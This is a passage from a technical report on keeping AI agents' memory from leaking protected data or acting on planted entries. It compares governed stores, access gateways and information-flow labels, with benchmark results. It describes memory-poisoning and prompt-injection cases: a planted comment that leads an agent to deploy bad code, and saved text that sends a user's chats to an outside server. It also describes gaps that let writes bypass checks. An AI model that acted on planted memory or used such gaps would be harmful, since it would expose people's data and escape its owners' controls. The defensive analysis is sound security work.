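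Information is easier to recognize when it first arrives, because it is still in a labelled field. Most of Redpanda's design operates at this point, where the boundary can remove records and fields from a tool's response before the model receives it. Millstone and colleagues tested a simplified prototype in 3,621 trials, using four models and imitation versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems companies use to track work. They counted a trial as a failure if protected data entered the agent's context, if an exact protected value appeared in the answer, or if the agent completed a forbidden change. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% with written instructions alone to 0.2% with the boundary.

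The agents also fulfilled users' requests less often, in 60.9% of trials, down from 79.1%, before weighting. In the weighted comparison, however, the share of trials that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 percentage points. In the office, the owner of the salary data could use such a boundary to keep pay fields from the shared assistant. That would have prevented the note, but the assistant could not have helped the manager with salaries on Monday.

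The argument also fails when the destination is closed. If the assistant cannot send anything outside the company, no memory can reach an outsider by that route. The check still treats every history alike, but the same answer is now right for all of them. This is Lampson's isolation applied to a single exit. It keeps the figure from an outside recruiter but not from the colleague, who receives it in the assistant's reply. Closing that exit would stop the colleague from using the assistant. Restricting replies to a fixed format, as the Agent Access Model does for its accounting agent, would not be enough if the format allowed totals.

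### A check that keeps a record of earlier reads

The argument also fails if the check has another input, a history h(t) of what the agent has read:

d(t) = C(a(t), s(t), r(t), h(t))

The two offices now differ on Friday, because only one history includes the salary file. Schneider gives a minimal example, a monitor with two states. It lets the program send messages until the program reads a file, then blocks every later attempt to send. Silverlock's Trust Ratchet is a more selective version of the same idea.

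Denning describes systems from the 1970s that did this with security classes. In one, a running program's class was the combination of the classes of everything it had read. That class could only rise, and anything the program wrote took on at least that class. The method errs on the side of caution. An action depends on the request and memory, and memory depends on what the agent has read, so the combined class covers whatever went into the action. Paraphrase no longer matters, because the check does not depend on recognising the figure. A change of principal does not matter either, as long as the check compares the combined class with what the current principal may see.

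A check of this kind blocks too much, because most of what an agent does after a protected read has nothing to do with that read. Once the assistant has opened the salary file, the check would stop it from telling the colleague which meeting rooms are free. If it also reads a medical certificate for one person and a draft contract for another, soon it is not allowed to send anything to anyone in the office. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, avoids combining labels over a whole session because this would make most memory unusable. Schneider recognised the same problem in stricter policies generally. They remain safe but rule out harmless runs, and the strictest of them permits no runs at all.

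Some recent checks use history more selectively. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes checks on single calls from checks that represent earlier execution. In the second group, SEAgent looks for patterns in a graph of an agent's interactions, and VIGIL checks the order of tool calls and how values pass between them. These can permit the room booking if its arguments visibly come from the calendar. But the survey notes that the operations a check covers depend on where the system places it. When a figure enters the model with ten other documents and comes out as part of a sentence, it has passed through P, where no tool call records what happened to it. The check must then either treat all ten documents as possible sources or risk missing one.

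An agent's access history, in any form, has to outlast the session. Denning showed why with a program split in two. The first part reads a secret yes-or-no value and changes a shared variable or leaves it alone, depending on that value. The second part starts later, reads the variable and works out the secret. Each part has its own security class, which only rises while that part runs, but the system discards the first part's class before the second begins. An agent whose access history ends with the session could leak a secret in the same way, through its memory directory instead of a shared variable.

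Keeping a label on the variable is not enough either, because leaving the variable unchanged also reveals information. Suppose that on Monday the manager tells the assistant to save a reminder, "check Leeds budgets with HR", only if the band goes above £60,000. A colleague who knows of this instruction and finds no reminder on Friday learns that the band stops at or below that figure, yet there is no note to label. Denning's remedy was to analyse the program in advance and raise the class of everything it might have changed, which is hard to imagine for an agent that decides what to write as it goes.

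Refusals can reveal information in much the same way. Denning warned that a program could deliberately commit violations that depended on a secret, letting the program's owner recover the secret from the record of stopped operations. In the office, if the assistant will budget for Bristol but refuses to budget for Leeds, the colleague can infer that it holds protected information about Leeds.

The history also has to be complete and in the right order. Millstone and colleagues require a trustworthy, ordered history for any rule about earlier events, but they did not test such rules. Keeping such a history is manageable when an agent has one job and one place for its notes. In the office, the history would have to cover every copy of the figure and be kept at least until the last copy was gone.

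## The case for keeping memory in a governed store

Accounting for every copy of the salary figure is easier if the office assistant has only one place to keep it. A governed store is a memory store that logs every read, write, change and deletion and checks each one against rules the agent cannot alter. Suppose the assistant starts each session with nothing from earlier ones and can recall past work only by requesting it from such a store. On Friday, the file server still has nothing to check, but the store receives a request for the Leeds note and can apply Friday's rules to it.

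### Turning recall into a request

The earlier formula for an agent's action was a(t) = P(m(t), q(t)), where m(t) was everything the agent retained. With a governed store, the harness clears m between sessions and the store holds the memory M(t). When a request q(t) arrives from principal s(t), the store applies the current rules r(t) and releases some of its contents:

v(t) = G(M(t), q(t), s(t), r(t))

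The agent then acts on what it has received:

a(t) = P(v(t), q(t))

A governed store checks notes before the model combines them. A check on the finished budgets could not tell whether a £62,000 figure came from the salary file or the published survey. The store can withhold a note based on the file and release one based on the survey, because they are still separate entries. If it withholds the file-based note, the model cannot paraphrase the salary figure in it or multiply that figure by three.

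The result is close to noninterference, provided that hidden entries do not otherwise affect what G releases, for example by changing the order of search results. The design also resembles Lampson's arrangement, in which a memoryless program could call other programs that the customer trusted. The model corresponds to the memoryless program, and the store to a trusted program it calls.

Even this ideal version has two gaps. The store checks an entry only on release, and the text then stays in the context window until the session ends. If the manager retrieves the note on Tuesday and keeps the session open until Friday, Wednesday's change does not affect the text already in the window. The store also cannot prevent inference from entries that the colleague is allowed to read, such as a list of four people and a total for their pay.

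### Putting the rules inside the memory

To apply Friday's rules, the store needs to know more about the note than its text. Orogat and Mansour (2026), in *Is Agent Memory a Database?*, argue that ordinary database operations are too narrow for this, because they create, read, update or delete one record at a time. The proposed alternative, Governed Evolving Memory, makes the rules part of the memory itself. With the letters changed slightly to avoid a clash with those above, the memory at time t is

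M(t) = (D(t), S(t), Π(t))

D is the content, S is the structure that links one item to another, and Π is the set of policies on access, adding, revising and forgetting. Memory changes according to

M(t+1) = U(M(t), I(t), O(t))

where I is new input and O is an internal operation, such as merging duplicates. The assistant's memory also had an update function U, but nothing restricted it. Here the software works out the proposed new state, tests it against the policies, and saves it only if it passes.

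In Orogat and Mansour's prototype, MemState, each policy consists of an event, a condition and an action. One policy flags any topic that depends on a field when that field changes. If the Leeds ceiling rose to £65,000, MemState would add the new figure with its date and source, keep £62,000 as history, and flag the hiring budget for revision. It would find the budget only if someone or something had recorded a link that carries changes from the ceiling to the budget, rather than one that merely shows the two are related.

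Orogat and Mansour call a memory correct if it meets six conditions. Queries return the latest value unless they ask for history. Every change obeys the policies, and a change to one item triggers a review of the items that depend on it. Provenance survives revision and forgetting. Active memory stays within a set size, and retrieving an item makes it less likely to fade. Most of these conditions are meant to keep memory accurate and manageable. None specifically covers who may read what, but the policy condition can, because the design treats each retrieval as a change to the memory and checks it against the policies.

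Treating reads as changes creates a new leak. Each retrieval raises an item's salience, the score that decides how prominent it is in later searches. If the manager asks about Leeds pay every day, the topic rises in the rankings for everyone who shares the memory. Orogat and Mansour warn that this can reveal one user's interests to another even when the content is protected. Treating reads as changes also makes erasure harder, since a deleted entry may already have influenced scores and provenance records elsewhere. Both problems remain open. MemState shows that such a store can be built on an existing graph database. Orogat and Mansour describe the argument that ordinary databases cannot meet the conditions as "structural claims, not theorems".

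### Conditions for reading and writing

Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give explicit rules for who may read and write. Most of them work at Volkswagen's digital services company. Each task has a security profile, a level of strictness from low to very high, which sets the limits in the rules. For user u, agent g and stored entry d, a read must meet four conditions:

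Read = [class(d) ≤ C] and [u ∈ ACL(d)] and [scope(d) ∩ Θ(g) ≠ ∅] and [purpose ∈ allowed purposes]

The entry's classification must not exceed the limit C. The user must be on its access control list, ACL(d). The entry's scope, such as "finance", must overlap with Θ(g), the scope open to the agent, and the task must have an approved purpose. For a proposed note n, a write must meet five:

Write = [class(n) ≤ C] and [owner(n) = u] and [scope(n) ⊆ Θ(g)] and [lifetime(n) ≤ τ] and [clean(n) = n]

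The user must own the note, its scope must lie entirely within the agent's, and it must expire within the retention limit τ. The last condition means a filter for forbidden content would leave the note unchanged.

If the Leeds note had the salary file's access list, the colleague's read on Friday would fail the second condition. The manager's read would also fail, as long as the note's list was updated to match Wednesday's change to the file. But the write rule doesn't require a note to inherit the access list or classification of the file it came from. If the harness classified the note as ordinary office information and put all staff on its list, the colleague could read it even with the rules working correctly.

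When several sets of rules apply at once, the algebra combines them by keeping the strictest profile, the tools and memory scopes they share, the smallest budget, and every requirement for approval or logging. Tripathi and colleagues prove that the combined rules never permit anything that one of the original sets forbids, and are no stricter than those sets require. If the office assistant passed a task to a payroll agent, the payroll agent could use only the memory scope that both agents share.

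The proofs assume that the software has the right facts. Tripathi and colleagues make this explicit by splitting the risk in two:

Pr(unsafe action allowed) ≤ Pr(wrong facts) + Pr(unsafe action allowed, given the right facts)

The algebra addresses only the second term. The paper's tests suggest that the first matters a good deal. The tests ran 1,936 events, 842 of which broke at least one policy, through the paper's system and through a simpler one based on user roles and lists of permitted tools. The paper's system intervened in 94.8% of the violations, compared with 67.1% for the simpler one. However, it completed fewer tasks (86.9% compared with 90.7%) and intervened unnecessarily more often (4.2% compared with 2.1%).

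For memory, it intervened in 111 of 116 attempts to retrieve too much and 79 of 86 attempts to write poisoned entries, either by refusing or by asking for approval. It missed retrievals mainly because documents had the wrong classification. Most of the writes it missed had harmful meanings that a filter for exact text did not recognize. These are the designers' results on their own test cases. They say their controls on memory across sessions are only partly built, and their proofs do not rule out an implementation that lets an agent bypass the check.

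### Five properties an entry should keep

Rules on individual reads and writes do not cover everything that happens to an entry between them. The *Always-On Agents* survey names five invariants, properties that should hold after every change to an agent's memory. It attaches them to a record with eight fields: the content, the authority behind it, its scope, whether it can change, its provenance, a link to the actions it influenced, its type (such as evidence, preference or policy) and a timestamp. Most memory systems explicitly represent only the content.

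| Invariant | What it requires | How the office assistant could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority monotonicity | An entry may influence an action only under a permission still in force, and a narrowed permission may not silently widen again | It uses the note to answer the manager on Friday, although her access ended on Wednesday |
| Scope non-expansion | No step may silently open an entry to more people, tasks or tools | It merges the manager's private note into a summary that the whole office can search |
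| Deletion propagation | Deleting an entry must also reach its summaries, embeddings, cached prompts and other derived records | An administrator deletes the note, but a search still returns the summary containing £62,000 |
| Provenance preservation | A condensed entry must keep enough of its history for someone to verify, attribute and revise it | The summary keeps the figure but loses the reference to the salary file |
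| Rollback traceability | Every action must have a link to the entries that justified it | The office finds out about the note but cannot tell which budgets used it |

Goguen and Meseguer left designers to decide whether a permitted read may keep its influence after the permission ends. Under authority monotonicity, it may not, so the assistant may not use the note even for the manager who first saw the figure. If an administrator restored her access on Thursday, the assistant could use the note again, because the administrator would have widened the permission openly.

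The properties depend on one another. Once the summary has lost its reference to the salary file, software cannot detect that Wednesday's change affects it, and a deletion may miss the summary too. Rollback traceability is probably the hardest property to achieve precisely. A store can log which ten notes it released before the assistant wrote a budget, but not which of them the model used. The office could still use the log to narrow down which budgets to review.

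Researchers have given these later stages much less attention than retrieval. Of the 435 works the survey classified, 269 dealt with retrieval and only 27 with rollback. Authority was the rarest of the six aspects of memory it looked for, appearing in 72 works. The survey maps the field without claiming to be a complete census, and a work could count toward a stage without enforcing anything there.

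### How Amazon checks requests for memory

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells AgentCore Memory, a hosted memory service for agents. In August 2026 it added controls that tie each request to the person behind it (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control*, 2026). The following account of the product comes from AWS itself.

The new controls address a weakness in how applications usually connect to the memory service. AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway* explains that an application normally calls the service directly, using one set of credentials for all its users. The service can verify the application but not the person it is working for. The developer's code must attach the right user to every request, and a mistake in that code could give the colleague the manager's notes.

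A gateway in front of the memory can take over that job. It handles each request in four steps:

1. It authenticates the caller. In the office, the assistant would pass on a signed token from the company's login system. The token contains claims, which are statements about the user such as a unique identifier.
2. It identifies the operation, such as retrieving records, and extracts details such as the namespace. A namespace works like a folder path for long-term memories.
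3. It evaluates the customer's policies, written in an open-source language called Cedar. It refuses anything that no policy permits, and a rule that forbids a request overrides any rule that permits it.
4. If the answer is yes, it forwards the request to the memory service.

A typical rule in AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory* requires the user named in the request to match the identifier in the token. For long-term memories, a rule can require the requested namespace to match one in the token. The gateway also tends to fail safely, refusing a request that lacks a detail the policy refers to, even if the request should have succeeded. Administrators can first test policies in a mode that logs decisions without blocking anything, but the policies don't protect the memory during that time.

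The gateway would treat Friday's request differently depending on where the assistant saved the note on Monday. The table applies if the assistant passes on the token of whoever is asking and each person's token lists the namespaces that person may use.

| Where the assistant saved the note | Colleague asks on Friday | Manager asks on Friday |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own namespace | Refuse | Release |
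| A namespace for the whole office | Release | Release |
| A namespace for people with access to the salary file | Refuse | Refuse, once her token reflects Wednesday's change |

Separating memory by user, as in the first row, solves the colleague's case but not the manager's. The gateway confirms that she is asking for her own notes, but it has no information that someone closed the salary file to her. "Today's rules" are the store's rules, and Wednesday's change was to the file server's rules. The approach in the third row gives the right answer in both cases because it connects the two systems. It works only if the office sets up such a namespace, the assistant uses it on Monday, and the login system removes the manager's claim on Wednesday.

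Access control depends on the token as well as the namespace. AWS says an application may send either the end user's token or the agent's own. If the office assistant sent its own, the gateway could not tell the manager from the colleague, so no Cedar rule could treat them differently. In older installations, the user names in stored memories may also not match the identifiers from the login system. AWS suggests matching on a different claim, separating memories by namespace, or using the new identifiers from then on.

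The gateway's policies can control 12 operations, but not the three that create, update or delete records in batches. Each batch request contains several records, which the policy engine cannot evaluate individually. Administrators can use AWS's general permission system to allow or block each batch operation as a whole. None of the three reads memory, so the colleague could not use them to retrieve the note. But if the office left batch creation open, the assistant could write the note to the shared namespace on Monday without a Cedar rule being applied to it, and the gateway would correctly release it on Friday.

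### Sharing memory among many agents

A large company may have dozens of agents that need to work from the same information. *Governed Memory* (Taheri, 2026) describes a system that the company Personize.ai built for this purpose. It stores free-text facts alongside typed fields, such as a number for the value of a deal, so other software can sort and filter them. The system scans for personal data and secrets and removes them, both before and after a model extracts facts from a document. It also selects the company policies relevant to each task and adds them to the agent's context. If a company changed its rule on outside email, every agent could receive the new version from one place, although agents might not always follow it.

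Personize.ai's system separates memory by organization, and can also limit a search to one entity, such as a particular customer. Taheri reports no leaks between entities in 500 adversarial queries, but this is a vendor's test of its own product, and it doesn't cover the problem in the office example. An entity filter would keep facts about Bristol out of a search about Leeds. The colleague is asking about Leeds, and the salary note belongs to that entity, so the filter would let the wrong person receive it. This is more likely because the system is designed to let any agent in the organization read and write shared memories about the same customers and deals.

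Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026) focus more on who wrote an entry and who should see it. In *Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, a preliminary report from IBM Research, they argue that a store is not enough because agent memory has several kinds of author. An agent records what it learned from a task, a user corrects it, another agent adds a fix, and the company publishes a rule. A database can save all four, but it does not by itself determine which takes precedence or who must approve an entry before other agents use it.

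Jayaram and colleagues propose middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the databases that hold their memories. It would keep memories private unless someone deliberately shared them, record where each came from, and decide whether to add, merge, replace, quarantine or reject a new one. The Leeds note would start as the manager's private memory, and sharing it would be a separate step that someone could review. They also want isolation to apply when software consolidates, publishes, deletes or audits memories, as well as when an agent searches them. A store that checked only searches could still merge the manager's note into a shared summary.

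The middleware would also connect to different agents through whatever mechanism each one offers, such as a hook that runs before every prompt. Developers often use several coding agents on the same project, each with its own notes, so governing only one agent's memory leaves out what the others have saved. IBM's open-source implementation covers an initial part of the design, including namespaces, visibility settings, provenance and handling of conflicting entries.

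Deletion is difficult even within a single store. MongoDB's *Agent Memory Inside the Harness* (2026) points out that many databases update their search indexes shortly after the records themselves, so a search can still return a memory that someone has just deleted. The delay may not matter to a person reading the results, but an agent could act on the entry immediately. When someone deletes an entry because it was wrong, MongoDB, which sells databases, recommends blocking access to it at once rather than waiting for the index to update. It also notes that one memory can combine facts from several systems and so be more sensitive than any of its sources. The right access list for such a memory may not exist in any of those systems.

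### Every route to memory has to pass the check

The case for a governed store assumes that the agent can reach its memories only through the store. Security engineers call this condition complete mediation, meaning that every access goes through the check. Fatmi's guarantee for actions needed it too. A missed route is harder to notice with memory, because an action leaves an effect somewhere, while an agent that reads an old note by another route just gives a better-informed answer and leaves nothing unusual in the store's log.

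Amazon's AgentCore Memory, for example, allows direct access by default, and adding a gateway does not by itself remove that access. To block it, the customer has to attach to the memory a policy that accepts only requests forwarded by the gateway. If the gateway calls the memory service under its own identity, as it does for users who sign in with tokens, existing permission rules about individual callers stop having any effect. AWS warns customers to write those rules in Cedar on the gateway instead.

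In *SuperLocalMemory 4.0*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) acknowledge this problem in their own product, a memory system that organizations can run on their own computers. They want every operation to have one authenticated user, one policy decision, one lasting receipt and one result that an auditor can verify. Version 4 enforces this on internal imports and on its main route for writing, which is a web interface. Other routes, including the command line and the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, will adopt the full controls in stages. They therefore describe full enforcement across the platform as a target.

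Processing time does not seem to be the obstacle. In one measurement, a governed write took 10.43 milliseconds at the median. About 0.4% of that time went to checking that the write belonged to the current version of the user's profile and tracking updates to each copy in a ledger. Most of the rest went to saving the data securely. The makers also ran 11 fault and mechanism tests 200 times each, and the component behaved as required in 2,199 of the 2,200 runs. But they caution that the runs were not independent, and no test covered the complete path from an agent's request to every stored copy.

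A check can also be on the right path and still do nothing. Bhardwaj and colleagues found ten mechanisms in their system that they had built and connected but that had no effect or produced misleading results. One was supposed to make the system forget less trusted facts sooner. It ran for every fact, but it looked for a column in a table that lacked it, when the column was in the next table. As a result, trust never changed the outcome, and no error message appeared. They now favour tests that fail if a mechanism has no effect, which is stricter than confirming that the software calls it. For the office, that would mean asking for the Leeds note as the colleague and checking that the refusal disappears when an administrator turns the policy off.

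Even a store with no gaps controls only what passes through it. The harness may still write Monday's transcript to disk, and a session that stays open may still have the figure in its context window. People also want some copies outside the store. If the assistant used the note to prepare a budget for the manager on Tuesday and saved the budget to a shared folder, the colleague could open it on Friday without going through the store.

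## The case for labels that stay attached to information

The store can't control the budget in the shared folder, but a rule could still apply to it if the file carried a mark of where its figures came from. A label marks information as secret or trusted. Software attaches the label to the information and passes it on to anything made from it. If the salary note had a label, the budget would inherit it, and the folder could check that label on Friday before opening the file for the colleague.

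*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, recommends using such labels alongside ordinary permissions, not in place of them.

### How labels work

The general name for this method is information-flow control. It starts with an order, so that software can tell which of two labels is stricter. Suppose the office uses three levels of secrecy and two of trust, with the stricter level on the right:

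public < internal < secret

trusted < untrusted

Each piece of information gets one secrecy level and one trust level. The note from the salary file is labeled (secret, trusted), and an email from an unknown recruiter is labeled (public, untrusted).

When the assistant makes something from several inputs, the result takes the stricter level of each kind. If one session reads both the note and the email, anything it produces has the combined label

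(secret, trusted) ⊕ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

This is the combining rule from Denning's model, applied to secrecy and trust at once. The result is stricter than either of the inputs.

The remaining part is a check wherever information leaves the agent, whether in a reply, a saved file or a tool call. The secrecy label limits who may receive the information, and the trust label limits what it may cause. For example, output labelled (secret, untrusted) may go only to people allowed to see pay data, and it may not determine who receives a payment.

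A label can also point to the source of the information. If the budget's label points to the salary file, the check can look up who may open that file today. Wednesday's change would then apply to Monday's note and Tuesday's budget without anyone finding them first. But every program that handles the budget has to preserve the label. If someone pastes the figures into a chat program that doesn't support labels, the link to the salary file is lost.

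An attack on ChatGPT's macOS app shows why both kinds of label matter. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, text from an untrusted page or document got into the app's saved memories, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to an outside server. A trust label could have stopped the saved text from acting as an instruction, and a secrecy label could have kept the conversations from leaving.

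### Why nearly everything becomes restricted

A session labelled (secret, untrusted) is almost useless for ordinary work. The assistant could no longer send the colleague an agenda, because its output is labelled secret, or use that output to change the calendar if calendar changes require trusted information. The session's label would impose both restrictions regardless of what the agenda contains.

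Memory makes this worse, because every note a session saves also takes the session's label. Suppose 1% of the entries in the assistant's memory are secret, 5% are untrusted, and each session reads 20 entries at random. The chance of reading at least one secret entry is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, and the chance of reading at least one untrusted entry is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If later sessions each read 20 of the notes that these sessions saved, about 98% of the later sessions become secret and practically all become untrusted. The numbers are invented and real searches are not random, but these labels will spread the same way in any store that agents keep reading from and writing to.

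Security researchers call this label explosion. *Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) measures its effect on 13 legitimate actions, including bank transfers and emails, attempted when the agent's context mixed trusted and untrusted material. A check on the combined label of the whole context refused all 13.

Information-flow systems usually allow exceptions. Declassification permits a specified release of secret information, so the office might let budgets covering ten or more posts leave without the pay restriction. Endorsement lets selected untrusted information count as trusted for a particular purpose, such as following the documentation for a new tool. A person can approve these exceptions. A digital signature can help them decide by showing who published the documentation, but the text may still be unsafe. If nearly everything has a strict label, someone has to approve exceptions constantly.

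### Labels on single entries

One way to slow the spread is to label each memory entry separately, as *AgentKernel* proposes. In its design, one layer assigns a label when content first arrives, the memory layer keeps that label and passes it on, and the layer that runs tools applies the resulting restrictions. All three layers are part of a system the agent cannot bypass.

The paper illustrates the need for labels that stay attached with a group of agents that review and deploy software. A comment on a proposed change contains a planted instruction. One agent saves a summary of the comment, and another later retrieves the summary, treats it as an ordinary fact, and deploys bad code. If the summary had inherited the comment's label, the deploying agent's tools could have blocked actions based on it.

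With labels on entries, a session takes on the salary note's restrictions only if it retrieves the note. The store can also leave the note out before the model reads anything. But if a session reads the salary note and nine other entries and then writes a new entry, the software must label the new entry, and it still cannot determine which of the ten the model used. *AgentKernel* offers a security analysis and a comparison with other systems but lists no experiments among its contributions.

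### Labels that entries inherit

Ouyang and Hou's system, MemLineage, records which earlier memory entries each new entry came from. Every approved writer, such as the user or the agent, signs what it saves with its own cryptographic key, so software can verify who wrote an entry and whether anyone has changed it. A log keeps a fingerprint of each entry, even after someone deletes the entry.

Signatures alone have a gap. If the agent summarizes a stranger's web page, the agent signs the summary and the signature is valid, but the contents still come from the stranger. MemLineage therefore also stores a list of each entry's parents, the entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Each parent p of an entry c has a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. Labels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, and a new entry inherits the highest label among its influential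 parents:

label(c) = max label(p), over all parents p with w(p, c) > T

Ouyang and Hou prove that an untrusted label survives any number of summaries as long as every weight along the way is above T, a threshold that the operator chooses. How much this guarantees in practice depends on the weights.

The simplest method gives everything the agent retrieved a weight of 1, which amounts to the strict combining rule. A second language model can instead score each parent's influence, or software with access to the internals of the agent's model can measure that model's attention to each entry.

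A label that depends on a score can disappear over several generations of summaries. In one simulation, the score began at 0.9 and fell by 30% with each new summary, reaching about 0.22 at the fifth. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label lasted through three summaries but was gone by the fifth. An entry with no parent above the threshold counts as trusted by default, so the label disappears without warning.

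Lowering the threshold protects more labels but brings back label explosion. MemLineage deals with this partly by checking only sensitive actions at the exit, and it can judge each part of an action separately. The agent may pay a bill with an untrusted note in its context, provided the account number comes from the bill. If the agent takes the number from the note, the software substitutes the one on the bill, or refuses the payment if it has no trusted value. This rule allowed 9 of the 13 mixed actions that the broader check had refused, and it blocked the attacker's values in all 13.

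The main evaluation compared MemLineage with signatures alone and with no defence, under three kinds of attack on memory. Without a defence, all three attacks succeeded. Signatures stopped only the attack that used an unregistered writer, while MemLineage stopped all three. Because the evaluation used scripted agents in place of language models, its results can show that the mechanism works as designed, but not how often a real agent would be fooled.

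The tests with live models were small. In one, an agent summarized an external document and recalled the summary in a later session. Without a defence, GPT-5.3-codex made the forbidden tool call in 5 of 20 trials (25%) and GPT-5.4-mini in 2 of 10 (20%). With MemLineage, neither model made the call, but with so few trials the true rates could be as high as 16% and 28%, respectively. GPT-5.2 never made the call, with or without a defence.

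Ouyang and Hou also tested MemLineage on six banking cases from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on agents. Without a defence, one of the six attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and all six succeeded against an agent set up to trust whatever its tools returned. With MemLineage, none succeeded against either agent. When MemLineage could substitute trusted values, the ordinary agent also completed five of its six original tasks, compared with two without a defence. But the trusted values came from the benchmark's correct answers, which stood in for bank records that a real company would have to label first.

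MemLineage's security also depends on recording every parent. If the software misses one, the label is lost. A stricter setting closed this gap by refusing sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent. However, it also blocked one of four legitimate tasks, a reminder the user had saved directly.

### Following meaning across sessions

MemLineage has to assign each entry's label when the agent writes it. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which reconstructs where the contents of an action came from after a run is over.

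In one NeuroTaint example, an agent saves a document on day 1 containing a confidential forecast of $84.6 million in revenue for a project called Atlas. On day 4 a user asks for an operations report, and the agent retrieves the document and includes the figure. A monitor that discards its labels when a session ends cannot connect the report to the document. NeuroTaint saves the label with the document, restores the label when the agent retrieves the document, and examines the flow of information after the agent has written the report.

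NeuroTaint first searches for a unique marker it added when the document arrived, then for overlapping text, and then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds none of these, the document may still have influenced a decision without leaving any of its words in the result. To test for this, NeuroTaint replaces the document with neutral text in a copy of the record and asks a language model whether the agent would still have taken the same action.

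Cai and colleagues built a benchmark of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a marked source actually reaches or influences the action. They ran each scenario five times with GPT-4.1-mini and took the majority result. They used FIDES, an earlier design that applies information-flow control to agents, for comparison.

| Result | NeuroTaint | FIDES |
|---|---|---|
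| Real flows found, out of 200 | 187 | 108 |
| Flows across sessions or between agents, out of 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Influence on a decision without copying, out of 40 | 37 | 17 |
| False alarms, out of 200 | 16 | 106 |
| False alarms where the output only resembled the source, out of 14 | 14 | 9 |

The large gap on flows across sessions is expected because FIDES does not keep labels between sessions. The setup may explain some of the remaining gap. FIDES flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. NeuroTaint also used a stricter similarity threshold for what Cai and colleagues call safe-control policies, 0.95 instead of the usual 0.60. If those policies cover the scenarios without a real flow, that setting would explain part of NeuroTaint's low false-alarm rate. On two older benchmarks, which count unsafe actions regardless of where information came from,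 the systems performed almost equally.

The last row of the table matters most for the office, where the budget resembles both the salary file and the published survey. NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the output was only similar in topic to a source.

A stronger model can remove many of these false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flows that NeuroTaint had flagged, it chose to block 179 of the 187 real ones and none of the 16 false ones. But it was deciding whether the action was unsafe, not where the information came from.

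NeuroTaint works after the event, so it doesn't prevent anything by itself. It would help the office find out that the colleague had received the salary figure, and which note led to it. The audit takes about a quarter of a second on average for each unit of a run.

### Labels for what an entry may be used for

MemLineage checks actions, but the colleague receives the salary figure in an answer. In *SAFE-Mem*, Li, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested MemLineage on answers too and found that attacks succeeded almost as often as with no defence. Their own system keeps untrusted information in memory and uses labels to limit what the agent may do with it.

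SAFE-Mem breaks stored text into single claims. Each claim has a kind, which reflects how far it would bind the agent if the agent accepted it:

description < attribute < preference < rule < permission

It also has an authority, which is the strongest kind its source is entitled to establish, and a scope, which identifies the person it applies to. The claim then counts as the weaker of its kind and its authority:

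level(c) = min(kind(c), authority(c))

Suppose a supplier's website states that the office has approved the supplier. The claim is worded as a permission, but it counts as a description because a website has authority only for descriptions. The assistant may use it to answer a question about the website, but not to place an order. For each new request, a language model determines which kind of claim the answer needs, and the store releases only claims of at least that level. Authority depends on how a sentence arrived, which the software records, so rewording the website cannot raise it, and only an explicit request from the user to remember something can.

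Li and colleagues compared SAFE-Mem with six other defences on MPBench, a benchmark of attacks on agent memory. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of 2,999 attacks in which the answer endorsed or acted on the planted memory, so lower is better. The second is the percentage of explicit requests to remember something, out of 249, that the agent later fulfilled, so higher is better. A-MemGuard compares retrieved memories with one another, and TMA-NM, as tested here, withholds everything derived from outside content.

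| Defence | GPT-5.6-terra | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7 / 75.9 | 49.8 / 79.5 | 10.9 / 71.5 | 41.1 / 78.3 |
| A-MemGuard | 13.1 / 70.3 | 41.0 / 73.5 | 7.1 / 56.2 | 18.7 / 64.7 |
| MemLineage | 24.6 / 72.3 | 45.4 / 81.1 | 8.3 / 67.9 | 37.4 / 76.7 |
| TMA-NM | 2.7 / 9.6 | 2.4 / 9.6 | 0.5 / 2.4 | 1.4 / 2.0 |
| SAFE-Mem | 2.6 / 86.3 | 6.2 / 85.9 | 1.5 / 84.3 | 1.9 / 83.1 |

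TMA-NM blocks all outside information from memory, and so loses information that users asked it to remember. SAFE-Mem protects memory nearly as well and still stores that information. Its protection comes from the label check. When Li and colleagues removed only that check, attack success on GPT-4o-mini rose to 62.3%, higher than with no defence. On a separate test of long conversations, SAFE-Mem's better storage and retrieval raised accuracy by 3 to 15 points, but the label check reduced that gain by nearly 4 points on the two GPT models.

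The protection held when the researchers rewrote the attacks to target individual parts of the design, and attack success changed by at most 1.4 points. SAFE-Mem did less well on harmless documents that only suggested something about the user. The agent still stated the suggestion as fact in about half of those cases, although this was an improvement for every model.

Scope mattered most in a test on medical records, where several users shared one memory and one of them had planted misleading entries. GPT-4o-mini wrote code for the wrong patient for 72.4% of the victim's questions, but SAFE-Mem blocked all of it. Without the scope check, 44.4% of the attacks ran. Giving each user a separate memory also stopped the attacks, but it removed 71.4% of the memories that harmless questions would have retrieved, while SAFE-Mem removed 2.0%. Judging by the percentages, the test probably had only about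 30 questions.

However, SAFE-Mem would not keep the Leeds figure from the colleague. It lets an agent use any stored claim to answer a request that needs only a description, whoever is asking. If the colleague asked what the salary file contained about Leeds, the agent could answer from its note. SAFE-Mem's labels govern what a memory may authorize, and MemLineage leaves secrecy to other systems. Most of the measured results for labels on agent memory are therefore about trust, not the secrecy the office needs.

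### Which inputs did the model use?

The main objection to labels is that nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs a model used to produce an output. Checks that use an agent's access history have the same problem. The software has to either assume that every input contributed or guess which ones did.

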